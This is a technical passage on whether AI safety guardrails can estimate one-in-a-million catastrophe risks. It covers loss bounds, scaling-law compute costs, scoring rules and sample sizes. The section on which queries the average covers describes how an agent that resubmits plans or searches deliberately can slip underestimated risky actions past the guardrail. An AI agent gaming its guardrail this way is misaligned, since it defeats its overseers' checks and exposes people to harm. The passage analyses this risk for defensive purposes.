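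### From an average to a share of queries

Markov's inequality limits how common large errors can be, given the average error. If a quantity is never negative and has an average of *m*, it can reach *v* or more in at most a fraction *m*/*v* of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above *m*. This applies to excess loss because the expected excess loss on each query is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

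A hundredfold underestimate of a risk of 1e-5 or more adds at least 3.6e-5 nats of excess loss. A guardrail with an average excess loss of *m* nats can therefore make such a mistake on at most a fraction *m*/3.6e-5 of its queries. Guaranteeing a fraction of at most one in a thousand requires an *m* of 3.6e-8 or less, and one in a million requires 3.6e-11 or less. If *m* is 0.01, the formula gives about 280, which rules nothing out because a fraction can't exceed 1. A guardrail could underestimate a risk of 1e-5 a hundredfold on every query and still have an average excess loss of only 3.6e-5 nats.

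A similar argument limits the harm directly. Suppose the guardrail releases an action whose true risk *p* is at least ten times the threshold. Its estimate must be below the threshold, so the excess loss on that query is at least *p*(ln 10 − 0.9), or 1.4*p*. The risk from such releases, averaged over all queries, is therefore at most *m*/1.4. To keep this at or below one in a million, *m* must be at most 1.4e-6 nats. This is less strict than 3.6e-8, because a mistake at a risk of 1e-5 does little expected harm if it happens on one query in a thousand. But with *m* at 0.01 nats, wrong releases could still carry an average risk of up to 0.7% per query.

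### What a loss curve can show

During training, developers see only the total loss. To find the excess, they must subtract the perfect predictor's loss, called the irreducible loss or floor, which nobody knows precisely for natural language. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the losses of 77 public models on web text from August 2026 and worked with a floor between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. The width of that range is about two million times 3.6e-8 nats.

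Changes in the loss are easier to measure than its distance from the floor, but they still can't be measured nearly this precisely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists limited tuning, random seeds and estimation noise as sources of error in every measured loss. Forecasts of the loss from smaller runs are also far too coarse. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 training runs to predict the final loss of seven larger ones in the same series. Its best method missed by 0.005 nats at 10^21 operations of training compute, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. The smallest of these errors is about 140,000 times the target. In a test on high-compute held-out runs, the best general formula in *Skaling* (2026) had an average error of 0.6%, which would be 0.012 nats on a loss of two nats.

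### How much compute would the guarantee take?

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as developers increase its size and training data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted data from a well-known 2022 study by DeepMind, usually called Chinchilla, and obtained

*L* = 1.8172 + 477.82/*N*^0.3473 + 2143.62/*D*^0.3672,

where *L* is the loss in nats per token, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant 1.8172 is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms make up the excess. Training takes about 6*ND* operations. If developers divide their compute between *N* and *D* in the best way, the excess falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.178. Cutting it tenfold then takes about 400,000 times as much compute.

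For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the formula gives a best size of about a trillion parameters, 16 trillion training tokens and an excess of 0.062 nats per token. The table shows how much more compute the targets above would require, with all three columns starting from that 0.062 nats. The exponent of 0.16 is from a second fit by Barkeshli and colleagues. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 on much smaller models.

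| Target | Average excess loss needed (nats) | Extra compute, exponent 0.178 | Exponent 0.16 | Exponent 0.093 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases at ten or more times the threshold add an average risk of at most 1e-6 | 1.4e-6 | 10^26 times | 10^29 times | 10^50 times |
| Hundredfold underestimates on at most one query in a thousand | 3.6e-8 | 10^35 times | 10^39 times | 10^67 times |
| Hundredfold underestimates on at most one query in a million | 3.6e-11 | 10^52 times | 10^58 times | 10^99 times |

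These figures rest on the strong assumptions that the guardrail's excess loss per query equals the model's excess loss per token and shrinks at the same rate, and that the power law holds far beyond the compute at which anyone has tested it, with unlimited data and no change in training methods. The calculation also treats all the remaining excess loss as if it came from the worst possible mistakes. It therefore gives the compute needed to guarantee accuracy at the threshold from average loss alone, and a guardrail could be accurate there with far less.

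The exponents of 26 and 35 are very rough. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for scaling laws that matched each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the matching laws differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss. The choice of exponent also needs care, because many published values describe total loss rather than excess loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that exponents near 0.05 usually apply to total loss and that Chinchilla's value of about 0.15 applies to the excess.

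Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed, but not by enough. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Another gain of that size would cover about four of the 35 orders of magnitude.

### Which queries does the average cover?

The limits from Markov's inequality apply when each kind of query is as common in use as it was in the test. If some kinds become up to *M* times as common, the average excess loss can rise to *M* times its tested value. Developers can tighten the limits for safety-relevant queries by giving them a larger share of training, as proposed for Scientist AI. But an agent that acts only on what the guardrail passes also shifts the mix towards queries whose risk was underestimated.

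Li, Han and Jun (2026) show in *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* that if a system generates *N* responses and picks the one that an imperfect reward model scores highest, its expected reward falls short of the best response's by at most *N* times the model's average error. Similarly, the excess log loss on the chosen candidate can't exceed the sum over all *N* candidates, so its expected value is at most *Nm*, where *m* is the average excess log loss per candidate.

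With a million candidate actions and an average excess loss of 3.6e-8 nats, the bound on excess loss for the chosen action is 0.036 nats. An excess loss that large would allow the guardrail to release an action with a true risk of about 0.5%, even though the predictor's average loss on ordinary queries meets the second target in the table.

Suppose every useful plan for an agent's task has a true risk of 1e-5. The guardrail underestimates this risk a hundredfold for one plan in a thousand, which it allows, and it blocks the rest. The agent submits plans until one is allowed. If the guardrail's mistakes are independent, the agent has a 50% chance of getting a plan through within 693 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000. The plan it carries out is always one whose risk the guardrail underestimated, even though the guardrail makes this mistake on only 0.1% of plans.

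Deliberate search can do worse because it can reach actions that almost never come up in testing. If an action is certain to cause a catastrophe and the guardrail estimates the probability of catastrophe at 1e-7, the excess loss on that action is 16.1 nats. But if such an action makes up one in 10^12 of the test queries, it raises the average excess loss by only 1.6e-11 nats, which is within even the strictest target in the table.

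### Tests on trained language models

The calculations so far show what errors are possible when average loss is low. Measuring the errors language models actually make requires knowing the true probabilities. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) therefore used an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to be learned, so they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on sentences from this language.

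After a million training sentences, the new models underestimated the probability of unseen sentences, by a larger factor for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared. The missing probability went to garbled text. When LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random edits to each sentence, such as swapping or deleting words, the model overestimated the probability of the heavily edited sentences.

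Part of this result is true by definition. For sentences that come from the true distribution, the average log-ratio of estimate to truth is minus the KL divergence, so any imperfect model must underestimate them on average. The more informative findings are that the error grew with rarity and that extra data did not remove it. The experiment also concerns single sentences, whose probabilities can be 1e-8 or far lower, whereas a catastrophe is a large set of possible outcomes. When a guardrail adds up the estimated probabilities of those outcomes, errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

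A later study of larger models gives indirect evidence that errors in the tail shrink more slowly than the average loss. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested models from four families with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's log loss on human text with its entropy, meaning its average log loss on text it generates itself. The two should be equal if the model's uncertainty is right. But the models' own text became more random as it got longer. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes produces a rare word it has hardly seen in training, and then makes errors as it continues from that word.

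On two collections of ordinary prose, this gap hardly shrank as the models grew. The fitted exponents were around zero for the older families and −0.13 for the newer ones, compared with about −0.2 and −0.35 on computer code. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold takes 10^10 times as much data. But the study measures the combined effect of many small errors over a long text, and doesn't show how wrong a model is about any particular rare event.

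In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested current models against exact probabilities, though these were of ordinary size. They wrote simulations of peer review, credit risk and covert messages between AI systems, and turned each case into a short memo that omitted some of the facts that decide the outcome. The simulation's rules determine the exact probability of each outcome given the memo. The models had to estimate this probability from the memo and some example cases with known outcomes.

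In the peer-review simulation, GPT-5.6 Luna had an average KL divergence of 0.199 nats without examples and 0.411 with 50 examples. Jev, a model built for making decisions, improved from 0.248 to 0.203. The lowest of these figures, 0.199, is still more than five million times the target of 3.6e-8 nats. The models had no advance information about the simulation's rules, so some of the error reflects that gap rather than a poor ability to estimate probabilities. However, a guardrail may also have to judge situations without information about their rules.

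None of the three experiments tests a current model on a one-in-a-million event with a known probability. Some research scores predictors by how many times too high or too low their estimates are, but for much more common events. In *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, Madani (2024) accepts estimates within about a factor of two, but applies this test only to probabilities above 0.01 or 0.001.

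### If the errors are smooth and shared

The worst cases above assume that a predictor's remaining error can be concentrated on a few queries. A trained network might instead make about the same error on every query, and developers could then use its accuracy at common probabilities to judge its accuracy in the tail.

A forecaster who says 40% when the chance of rain is 30% has log-odds that are 0.44 too high. If a predictor's log-odds were wrong by that amount on every query, its estimates of tiny probabilities would be off by a factor of only 1.6, even though its average excess loss could be around 0.02 nats.

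An error that grows in proportion to the log-odds is more dangerous, but developers could detect it. Suppose a predictor exaggerates all log-odds by 40%. It estimates 23% when the true probability is 30%, which adds 0.011 nats to its average loss on such events. It also gives a risk of 1e-5 a probability of 1e-7, as in the running example. To keep estimates at 1e-5 within a factor of two, developers would need to know the exaggeration to within about 6%. They could measure it that precisely from about 7,000 outcomes with a true probability of 30%, and then correct every estimate without observing a catastrophe.

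This would work only if the relationship between estimated and true log-odds were the same at 30% as at one in 100,000, and the same for every kind of query, including those an agent finds by searching for weaknesses. Good calibration alone is not enough. Suppose that one action in a hundred has a risk of 1e-5, the others have none, and the guardrail can't tell them apart. It gives each action a probability of 1e-7, which is exactly right on average but a hundred times too low for the dangerous action.

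Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether a shared correction would improve models' predictions. It reduced the log loss of 45 public checkpoints on new text by less than 0.34%, which suggests that they have no large shared distortion at common probabilities. A distortion limited to tiny probabilities could still go unnoticed, since it would have a negligible effect on log loss. In smaller models that the researchers trained themselves, the correction removed less than 1% of the estimated excess loss. Most of the error in those models therefore varies by context, and a single correction cannot remove it.

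The evidence from the artificial language is mixed. LeBrun and colleagues found that the average error changed smoothly with a sentence's true probability, as the optimistic case requires. But among sentences of about the same rarity, the model underestimated the probabilities of natural ones and overestimated those of heavily edited ones, so no correction based on the estimated probability alone could fix both errors.

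Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared models of similar size, most of which differed only in the random seed used for training. As the models grew, the disagreement between them shrank more slowly than their shared error, so a growing share of the error was specific to each model. How fast that share grows depends on the irreducible loss, which is uncertain. The models also disagreed more on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. Developers can detect the model-specific error by training several models and comparing their answers, but they can't detect mistakes that all the models make this way.

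## Can a different loss function make a predictor care about tiny probabilities?

In the running example, the hundredfold underestimate adds only 3.6e-5 nats to the average log loss. Some other proper scoring rules penalise this error far more heavily.

### Losses as sums over thresholds

Suppose an operator refuses an action when its estimated risk of catastrophe exceeds a threshold *c*. If we scale the outcomes so that the action gains *c* when it is safe and loses 1 − *c* when it causes a catastrophe, then *c* is the break-even risk. If the true risk is *p*, a wrong decision loses the difference between *p* and *c* on average. The operator decides wrongly only when *c* lies between the estimate *q* and the true risk *p*.

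Now suppose that many operators with different thresholds rely on the same estimate, and give each threshold a weight *w*(*c*). For an underestimate, their combined expected loss from wrong decisions is

∫ (*p* − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*, taken from *c* = *q* to *c* = *p*.

For an overestimate, the integral runs from *p* to *q* and the bracket becomes *c* − *p*.

This sum is also the excess loss of a proper scoring rule. Any non-negative weight function produces such a rule, and the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule for a yes/no event has this form. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls the technical conditions immaterial in practice and notes that the true probability is the only best report if the weight is positive almost everywhere. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the identity in a betting simulation. Adding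 up the extra costs over all thresholds, using the weight for log loss, reproduced the measured gap in log score to four decimal places.

A loss function therefore determines how much weight each threshold gets. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives threshold *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is almost exactly 1/*c* when *c* is tiny. Each tenfold range of tiny thresholds, such as 1e-7 to 1e-6, therefore has almost the same total weight as the next. The excess loss in the running example is still tiny, because a catastrophe is a loss of about 1 in these units and a wrong decision at any threshold between 1e-7 and 1e-5 adds at most 1e-5 to the expected loss.

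That changes if each mistake is measured in units of the action's benefit. Dividing *p* − *c* by *c* gives *p*/*c* − 1, the regret formula derived earlier for a single refusal threshold. Keeping equal weight on each tenfold range makes the combined weight 1/*c*², and the integral becomes

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

This is the Itakura–Saito loss, named after two researchers on speech analysis. It depends only on the ratio of the truth to the estimate.

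| Loss | Weight | True 1e-5, estimate 1e-7 | True 1e-5, estimate 1e-3 | True 1e-9, estimate 1e-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 9.8e-11 | 9.8e-7 | 9.8e-19 |
| Log loss | 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) | 3.6e-5 | 9.4e-4 | 3.6e-9 |
| Itakura–Saito | 1/*c*² | 94.4 | 3.6 | 94.4 |

For a rare event with true probability *p*, log loss penalizes a hundredfold underestimate by about 3.6*p* and a hundredfold overestimate by 94.4*p*. Itakura–Saito loss reverses the two, penalizing the underestimate by 94.4 and the overestimate by 3.6, whatever the value of *p*.

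### When the weight makes a difference

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent every true probability, all strictly proper losses lead to the same predictor. The weight a loss puts on errors at each probability matters when the model can't fit all the probabilities accurately. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, recommend concentrating that weight around the threshold that will be used for decisions, an approach they call tailoring.

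They demonstrated this on artificial data in which the true probability rises like a spiral staircase over a square. The boundary between probabilities above and below any given level is a straight line, but the lines for different levels are not parallel. A standard logistic model can produce only parallel boundaries. When it was trained on log loss, its 30% boundary was at the wrong angle. When the same kind of model was trained on a loss with its weight concentrated around 30%, the boundary was close to the true one.

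The benefit was smaller on medical records from a diabetes study. Over repeated random splits of the data, a loss weighted towards high probabilities clearly beat log loss at a threshold of 95% and was slightly worse at 50%. Buja and colleagues expect tailoring the loss to help rigid models more than flexible ones, so a large neural network may gain little from it.

A loss function can also be tailored too narrowly. If all the weight sits at one in a million, the loss is just the regret at that threshold. Estimates of 1e-7 and 1e-12 then receive the same loss, as do estimates of 1e-5 and 50%, so a designer who later moved the threshold could not rely on the estimates.

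### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is exactly zero and the true probability is not, and some methods of rare-event estimation do return zero. Wu and Hilton, who used this loss to compare such methods on language models, first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In real use nobody would have those. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses that needs no such adjustment, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. Its weight is

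*w*(*c*) = (*c* + *ε*)^(−*α*),

where *ε* is a tiny positive shift and *α* controls how steeply the weight rises towards zero. The weight never exceeds *ε*^(−*α*), so the excess loss stays finite even at an estimate of zero. Without the shift, *α* = 0 gives squared error (up to a factor of two) and *α* = 2 gives Itakura–Saito.

For a given factor of error, the unshifted loss is proportional to *p*^(2 − *α*). Parulekar and Liu divide by this quantity before averaging over events, so that an error by a given factor counts the same however rare the event is. The shift alters this only slightly for estimates above zero. In their tests on probabilities between 1e-9 and 1e-5, with estimates up to ten times too high or too low, the shift changed the loss by less than 5%.

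The relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates depend on *α*. Replacing *α* with 3 − *α* swaps the penalty for an estimate that is too low by a given factor with the penalty for one that is too high by the same factor, so the two are equal at *α* = 1.5. The table gives the penalties for a hundredfold error, ignoring the shift.

| *α* | 100 times too low | 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
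| 1 (log loss, for rare events) | 3.6 | 94.4 |
| 1.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 94.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4,900 | 0.49 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest *α* = 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally and between 3 and 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where an auditor will tolerate many false alarms. At these high values the loss barely penalizes overestimates. With *α* = 3 the penalty for an overestimate never reaches 0.5, however large the error, so an estimator that answers 50% to every query scores better than one whose estimates are slightly more than two times too low. Even at *α* = 2, always answering 50% when the true risk is 1e-5 incurs a penalty of 9.8, less than the penalty for a fourteenfold underestimate. A guardrail chosen by such a loss alone might refuse everything. The choice of *α* also affects which method scores best. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, raising it from 1.5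 to 2 was enough to favour a method that tends to overestimate.

Another setting, the rarity premium *γ*, multiplies each event's loss by *p*^(−*γ*). With *γ* = 1, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much at the same relative error. The multiplier depends on the true probability, not the estimate, so it gives no incentive to misreport. But it gives the most weight to the events whose true probabilities are least certain. In the benchmark that Parulekar and Liu used, the reference value for a probability of 1e-9 comes from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion samples.

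They compare four losses on the properties they want for rare events:

| Property | Squared error | Itakura–Saito | Squared error of logarithms | SPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for the same factor at any rarity | No | Yes | Yes | Approximately |
| Finite when the estimate is zero | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Heavier penalty for underestimates | No | Yes | No | Adjustable |
| Proper scoring rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

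Keeping the loss finite partly weakens the first property. With *α* = 2 and a shift of 3.3e-13, one of the values used in the experiments, a zero estimate gives a loss of about 3,000 if the true probability is 1e-9 and about 30 million if it is 1e-5. A few zero estimates for the less rare events could therefore dominate a benchmark average.

### When outcomes are only yes or no

Parulekar and Liu compute their loss from known true probabilities. Developers training a guardrail would see only whether each action caused harm. Itakura–Saito loss can be computed from such outcomes too, because apart from a term that does not involve the estimate it is linear in *p*. With *y* equal to 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, the loss becomes

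ln(*q*) + *y*/*q*.

Its expected value is lowest at *q* = *p*, as it should be. But when *y* is 0, only ln(*q*) remains, and this falls without limit as *q* approaches zero. If the training data contain no catastrophe, the model can keep improving its score by lowering its estimates. Log loss also favours lower estimates in that case, but only by a bounded amount. Buja and colleagues show that a loss is bounded below only if its weight rises more slowly than 1/*c*² near zero, and they knew of no proposed loss that broke this condition. Adding a shift restores the bound, but an estimate of zero still gets the best score if the data contain no catastrophe.

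The new weight does not add evidence either. For any smooth proper loss, the slope with respect to the estimate *q* is (*q* − *y*)*w*(*q*), so changing the weight multiplies the effect of every outcome at a given estimate by the same number. If the current estimate is 1e-7 and training adjusts its log-odds, then under log loss a harmless outcome pushes the log-odds down with a strength of 1e-7 and a catastrophe pushes them up with a strength of about 1. Under Itakura–Saito, the strengths are about 1 and 10 million. In both cases, it takes about ten million harmless outcomes to offset one catastrophe.

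Larger steps do make the model correct the error faster once catastrophes are in the data, and they give a query with a tiny estimated risk more weight when the model must trade it off against ordinary queries. But they also make the loss noisier. When the estimate *q* equals the true probability *p*, the variance of the Itakura–Saito loss on one query is about 1/*p*, which is 100,000 for a risk of 1e-5. Over a million queries at that risk, an estimate that is half the truth has an average loss 0.31 higher than the true probability does, with a standard error of 0.32. Under log loss, the difference is 1.9e-6 and the standard error is 2.2e-6. The difference is about one standard error in both cases, so the two estimates are about equally hard to tell apart under either loss.

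The choice of loss does change how much evidence it takes to prefer the higher of two estimates. Suppose developers must choose between 1e-5 and 1e-7 after a million similar queries. The higher estimate has the lower squared error once there have been six catastrophes, the lower log loss after three and the lower Itakura–Saito loss after one. Switching earlier protects against underestimates but increases false alarms. If the true risk is 1e-7, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe in the million queries, which is enough to switch under Itakura–Saito. With no catastrophes, 1e-7 has the lower loss under all three. If the true risk is 1e-5 and there have been only 100,000 queries, there is a 37% chance of seeing no catastrophes and so preferring the lower estimate.

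### Squared log-ratios

A more direct way to penalise relative error is to square the logarithm of the ratio,

(ln *q* − ln *p*)².

The squared error of logarithms, listed in the table of properties, gives a loss of 21.2 for a hundredfold error in either direction, whatever the size of *p*. It is not a proper scoring rule. Developers can't replace *p* with a yes/no outcome, because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

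Using uncertain values of *p* instead introduces a bias if the loss is the squared log-ratio. Suppose two kinds of action look identical to the guardrail and are equally common, one with a risk of 1e-5 and the other with a risk of 1e-7. The correct estimate for such an action is the average, 5.05e-6, and minimizing Itakura–Saito loss gives this value. Minimizing squared log-ratios averages the logarithms, which gives an estimate of 1e-6, about five times too low and exactly at the refusal threshold.

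Squared log-ratios work well when a program can calculate the target. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a kind of model that Bengio helped to develop, build an object step by step and aim to produce each object *x* with a probability proportional to a given positive score *R*(*x*). One way to train them, trajectory balance, uses a squared log-ratio. If there is only one way to build each object, the loss is

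(ln(*Z* *q*(*x*)) − ln *R*(*x*))²,

where *q*(*x*) is the model's probability of producing *x* and *Z* is a learned constant that stands for the sum of all the scores. (If there are several ways, the loss also accounts for the probability of each route.) When the loss is zero for every object, the probabilities are exactly proportional to the scores.

This avoids the noise of yes/no outcomes. One visit to an object is enough to compute the ratio between *Zq*(*x*) and *R*(*x*), even if *q*(*x*) is 1e-7. In Bayesian inference, *x* can be a hypothesis and *R*(*x*) its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. A program may be able to compute both factors without knowing the posterior.

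But the program must sample the object first. If training samples come from the model itself, an object with a probability of 1e-7 appears about once in ten million samples, and an important hypothesis that the model has missed may never appear. Developers can reach more of the rare objects by sampling from another distribution, if they have some idea where to look. Having a score for each hypothesis also doesn't provide a score for the catastrophe, because nobody can evaluate the true chance that an action ends in disaster the way a program evaluates *R*(*x*).

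### Selten's objection

Researchers disagree about whether a loss function should react strongly to tiny probabilities. The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive. It treats small differences between small probabilities as very important, and it gives an infinite penalty to a theory that assigns zero probability to something that then happens, even if the theory is otherwise excellent.

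Selten preferred squared error partly because of a property he called neutrality. Bickel (2007) explains in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that a rule is neutral if swapping the truth and the estimate leaves the expected loss unchanged, and that Selten proved squared error is the only neutral rule. Neutrality suits a contest between two theories when nobody knows which is right and the direction of the error doesn't matter. But the direction matters at a refusal threshold of one in a million, where releasing an action with a true risk of 1e-5 has ten times the regret of refusing one with a true risk of 1e-7.

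One argument for the logarithmic rule is that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only proper rule whose score depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that happened. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that this holds even without the original proof's smoothness assumption. Bickel notes that under other rules a forecaster can give the correct answer a higher probability than a rival does and still score worse. The practical difference is often small. In exam data from 1,030 Stanford students who assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers, the rankings by total score under the logarithmic and quadratic rules had a correlation of 0.991. But exam questions with four answers don't test probabilities near one in a million. The argument for the logarithmic rule also doesn't apply to yes/no events, because the probability of one outcome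 determines the probability of the other.

A second argument also applies to yes/no events. Differences in log loss are the logarithms of Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour one predictor over another. If a catastrophe happens after one predictor gave it a probability of 1e-5 and another gave it 1e-7, that event favours the first by 100 to 1. The log losses differ by ln(100), or 4.6, while the squared errors differ by only 0.00002. The sensitivity that Selten disliked is correct for deciding which predictor the evidence supports.

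The threshold representation separates this question from how much harm errors do. If nobody will act on a threshold below 1%, there is no practical reason to give such thresholds much weight, and Selten's objection is sound. Buja and colleagues add that a rigid model trained to do well at both extremes may do badly at both. The loss function for a guardrail needs weight near the guardrail's threshold, and on a range of lower thresholds if the stakes vary. It does not need an infinite penalty for an estimate of zero, since estimates of zero and 1e-7 lead to the same decision at a threshold of one in a million.

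### Tail properties that no score can assess

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a result that sounds as if it rules out any scoring rule for catastrophes. It concerns forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of deaths in an accident, and features of the quantity's distribution that they call max-functionals. If two distributions are mixed in any proportion, a max-functional of the mixture equals the larger of its values for the two distributions. One example is the largest possible number of deaths. Another, for heavy-tailed distributions, is the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the probability falls as the number of deaths rises.

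No scoring function has an expected value that is lowest only at the true value of a max-functional, unless the functional is constant. Suppose one kind of accident can kill at most 100 people and another can kill at most a million. Any mixture of the two has a maximum of a million, even if the second kind makes up only one accident in a trillion. The difference between the expected scores of the answers "100" and "a million" changes linearly with the second kind's share of accidents. "100" must have the lower expected score when that share is zero, and "a million" must have the lower one when it is one. The two answers therefore tie at some share in between, even though only "a million" is correct there.

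Asking for the whole distribution does not solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb show that for any proper scoring rule with finite expected scores, a forecast can come as close as desired to the best expected score and still have the wrong extreme value index. They construct such a forecast by mixing a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. As the share shrinks, the expected score approaches its best value, but the index stays wrong. Earlier work had already found this weakness in a popular score that puts extra weight on the tail.

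The theorem does not cover the probability of a fixed event, such as an accident that kills more than a million people. That probability is the average of a variable that equals one when the event happens and zero otherwise, and Brehmer and Strokorb give averages as the simplest example of something a scoring function can assess. Squared error, log loss and the shifted-power losses can therefore assess it. The theorem does matter for a guardrail that extrapolates from frequent small accidents to rare large ones, because such extrapolation often relies on the extreme value index, and no expected score can single out the index's true value.

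For a fixed event, the obstacle is having too few observations. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that even when a suitable score exists, its average may vary too much to compare forecasts using samples of practical size. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also distinguishes tail features that no score can elicit from rare events that need large samples under any score.

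## How much data does it take to know a one-in-a-million probability within a factor of two?

It takes about ten million trials to estimate a probability of one in a million to within a factor of two by counting. That many trials would produce about ten events, and the relative accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of events rather than the number of trials.

### Counting events

Suppose developers run *n* independent trials of an event with probability *p*, and use the fraction of trials in which it happens as their estimate. The standard deviation of this fraction is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative standard error,

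√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

For small *p*, the relative standard error is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of events. Reducing it to 10% therefore takes about 100 events, or 100 million trials at *p* = 1e-6.

Additive accuracy takes far fewer trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 trials put the observed fraction within one percentage point of the true probability with 95% confidence, whatever that probability is. But an event with a probability of one in a million has a 98% chance of never happening in 18,000 trials, in which case the estimate is zero.

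| Expected events | Trials at *p* = 1e-6 | Relative standard error | Chance that the estimate is within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100% | 55% |
| 4 | 4 million | 50% | 89% |
| 10 | 10 million | 32% | 97% |
| 100 | 100 million | 10% | over 99.99% |

The trials must also resemble the action in question in every respect that affects its risk. Since developers can't let real catastrophes happen, most of the trials would have to be simulations.

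### When nothing happens

If the event never happens in *n* trials, developers can still bound its probability. The chance of seeing no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So after *n* trials without an event, the probability is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. Bounding a risk at one in a million takes about three million event-free trials. If one event occurs, the same bound takes about 4.7 million trials.

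The rule gives only an upper bound on the risk. Three million event-free trials are compatible with a risk of 1e-6 and with a risk of 1e-12. The test also rejects many actions that are safe enough. An action with a risk of 5e-7, half the threshold, has a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without an event. Even an action with a risk of 1e-7 has only a 74% chance.

Detecting the hundredfold mistake in the running example takes much less data. Developers could run 300,000 trials and conclude that the risk is 1e-5, rather than 1e-7, if they see at least one event. They would miss a true risk of 1e-5 about 5% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time when the true risk is 1e-7. Telling 1e-6 from 2e-6 with error rates of at most 5% takes about 17 million trials.

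### Many events from one sample

A guardrail has to estimate the probabilities of many kinds of harm, and one sample can be used for all of them if it is a relative approximation, which combines relative and additive accuracy. Developers choose a floor *f* and a relative error *δ*. For every event in a given collection whose true probability is at least *f*, the sample frequency must be within a fraction *δ* of that probability. For rarer events, it only has to be within the fixed amount *δf*.

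Har-Peled and Sharir (2009), in *Relative (p, ε)-Approximations in Geometry*, explain why the floor is necessary. Without one, a guarantee on relative error would require every event that never occurs in the sample to be impossible, and in general only a complete count can ensure that.

For a finite collection of *m* events, the required sample size follows from a standard bound on each event's error and the fact that the chance of any failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. Csikós and Mustafa (2020), in *Optimal Approximations Made Easy*, give it as

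(3/(*fδ*²)) × ln(2*m*/*γ*),

where *γ* is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails for any event. Take a floor of 1e-6, a relative error of one half and a 5% chance of failure. A single event then requires 44 million samples, a million events require 210 million, and a billion require 290 million. The bound is somewhat loose for one event, but the cost of adding more events is remarkably small.

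With this guarantee, an event whose frequency is below 5e-7 has a true probability below 1e-6. A guardrail that refuses whenever the frequency is 5e-7 or more would therefore never release anything whose true probability is 1e-6 or more.

The collection can even be infinite if it is simple enough. Its complexity is measured by the VC dimension *d*, the size of the largest set of outcomes that the events can divide in every possible way. Li, Long and Srinivasan (2001) proved in *Improved Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Learning* that a sample of size

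(*c*/(*fδ*²)) × (*d* ln(1/*f*) + ln(1/*γ*))

is enough, where *c* is a constant, and that no bound can be better by more than a constant factor. An additive guarantee with an error of *δf* would give the same accuracy above the floor. But Har-Peled and Sharir note that the known bounds for it require about 1/*f* times as many samples, which is roughly a million times as many at this floor if logarithms are ignored.

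These results concern the probability of an event across the whole population of actions, but a guardrail has to estimate the risk of a particular action. Suppose one kind of action makes up a thousandth of the population and has a one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe. The probability that a random action is of this kind and causes a catastrophe is then 1e-9. To cover this event, developers must lower the floor to 1e-9, which raises the number of samples needed from 210 million to 210 billion.

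### Outcomes that have never occurred

Catastrophes are likely to be missing from the data. Statisticians call the total probability of all outcomes that don't appear in the sample the missing mass. The usual estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the fraction of the sample made up of outcomes that occur exactly once. If 200 outcomes occur once each in a sample of a million, the estimated missing mass is 0.0002. The estimate is almost exactly right on average, and its additive error is small for every distribution.

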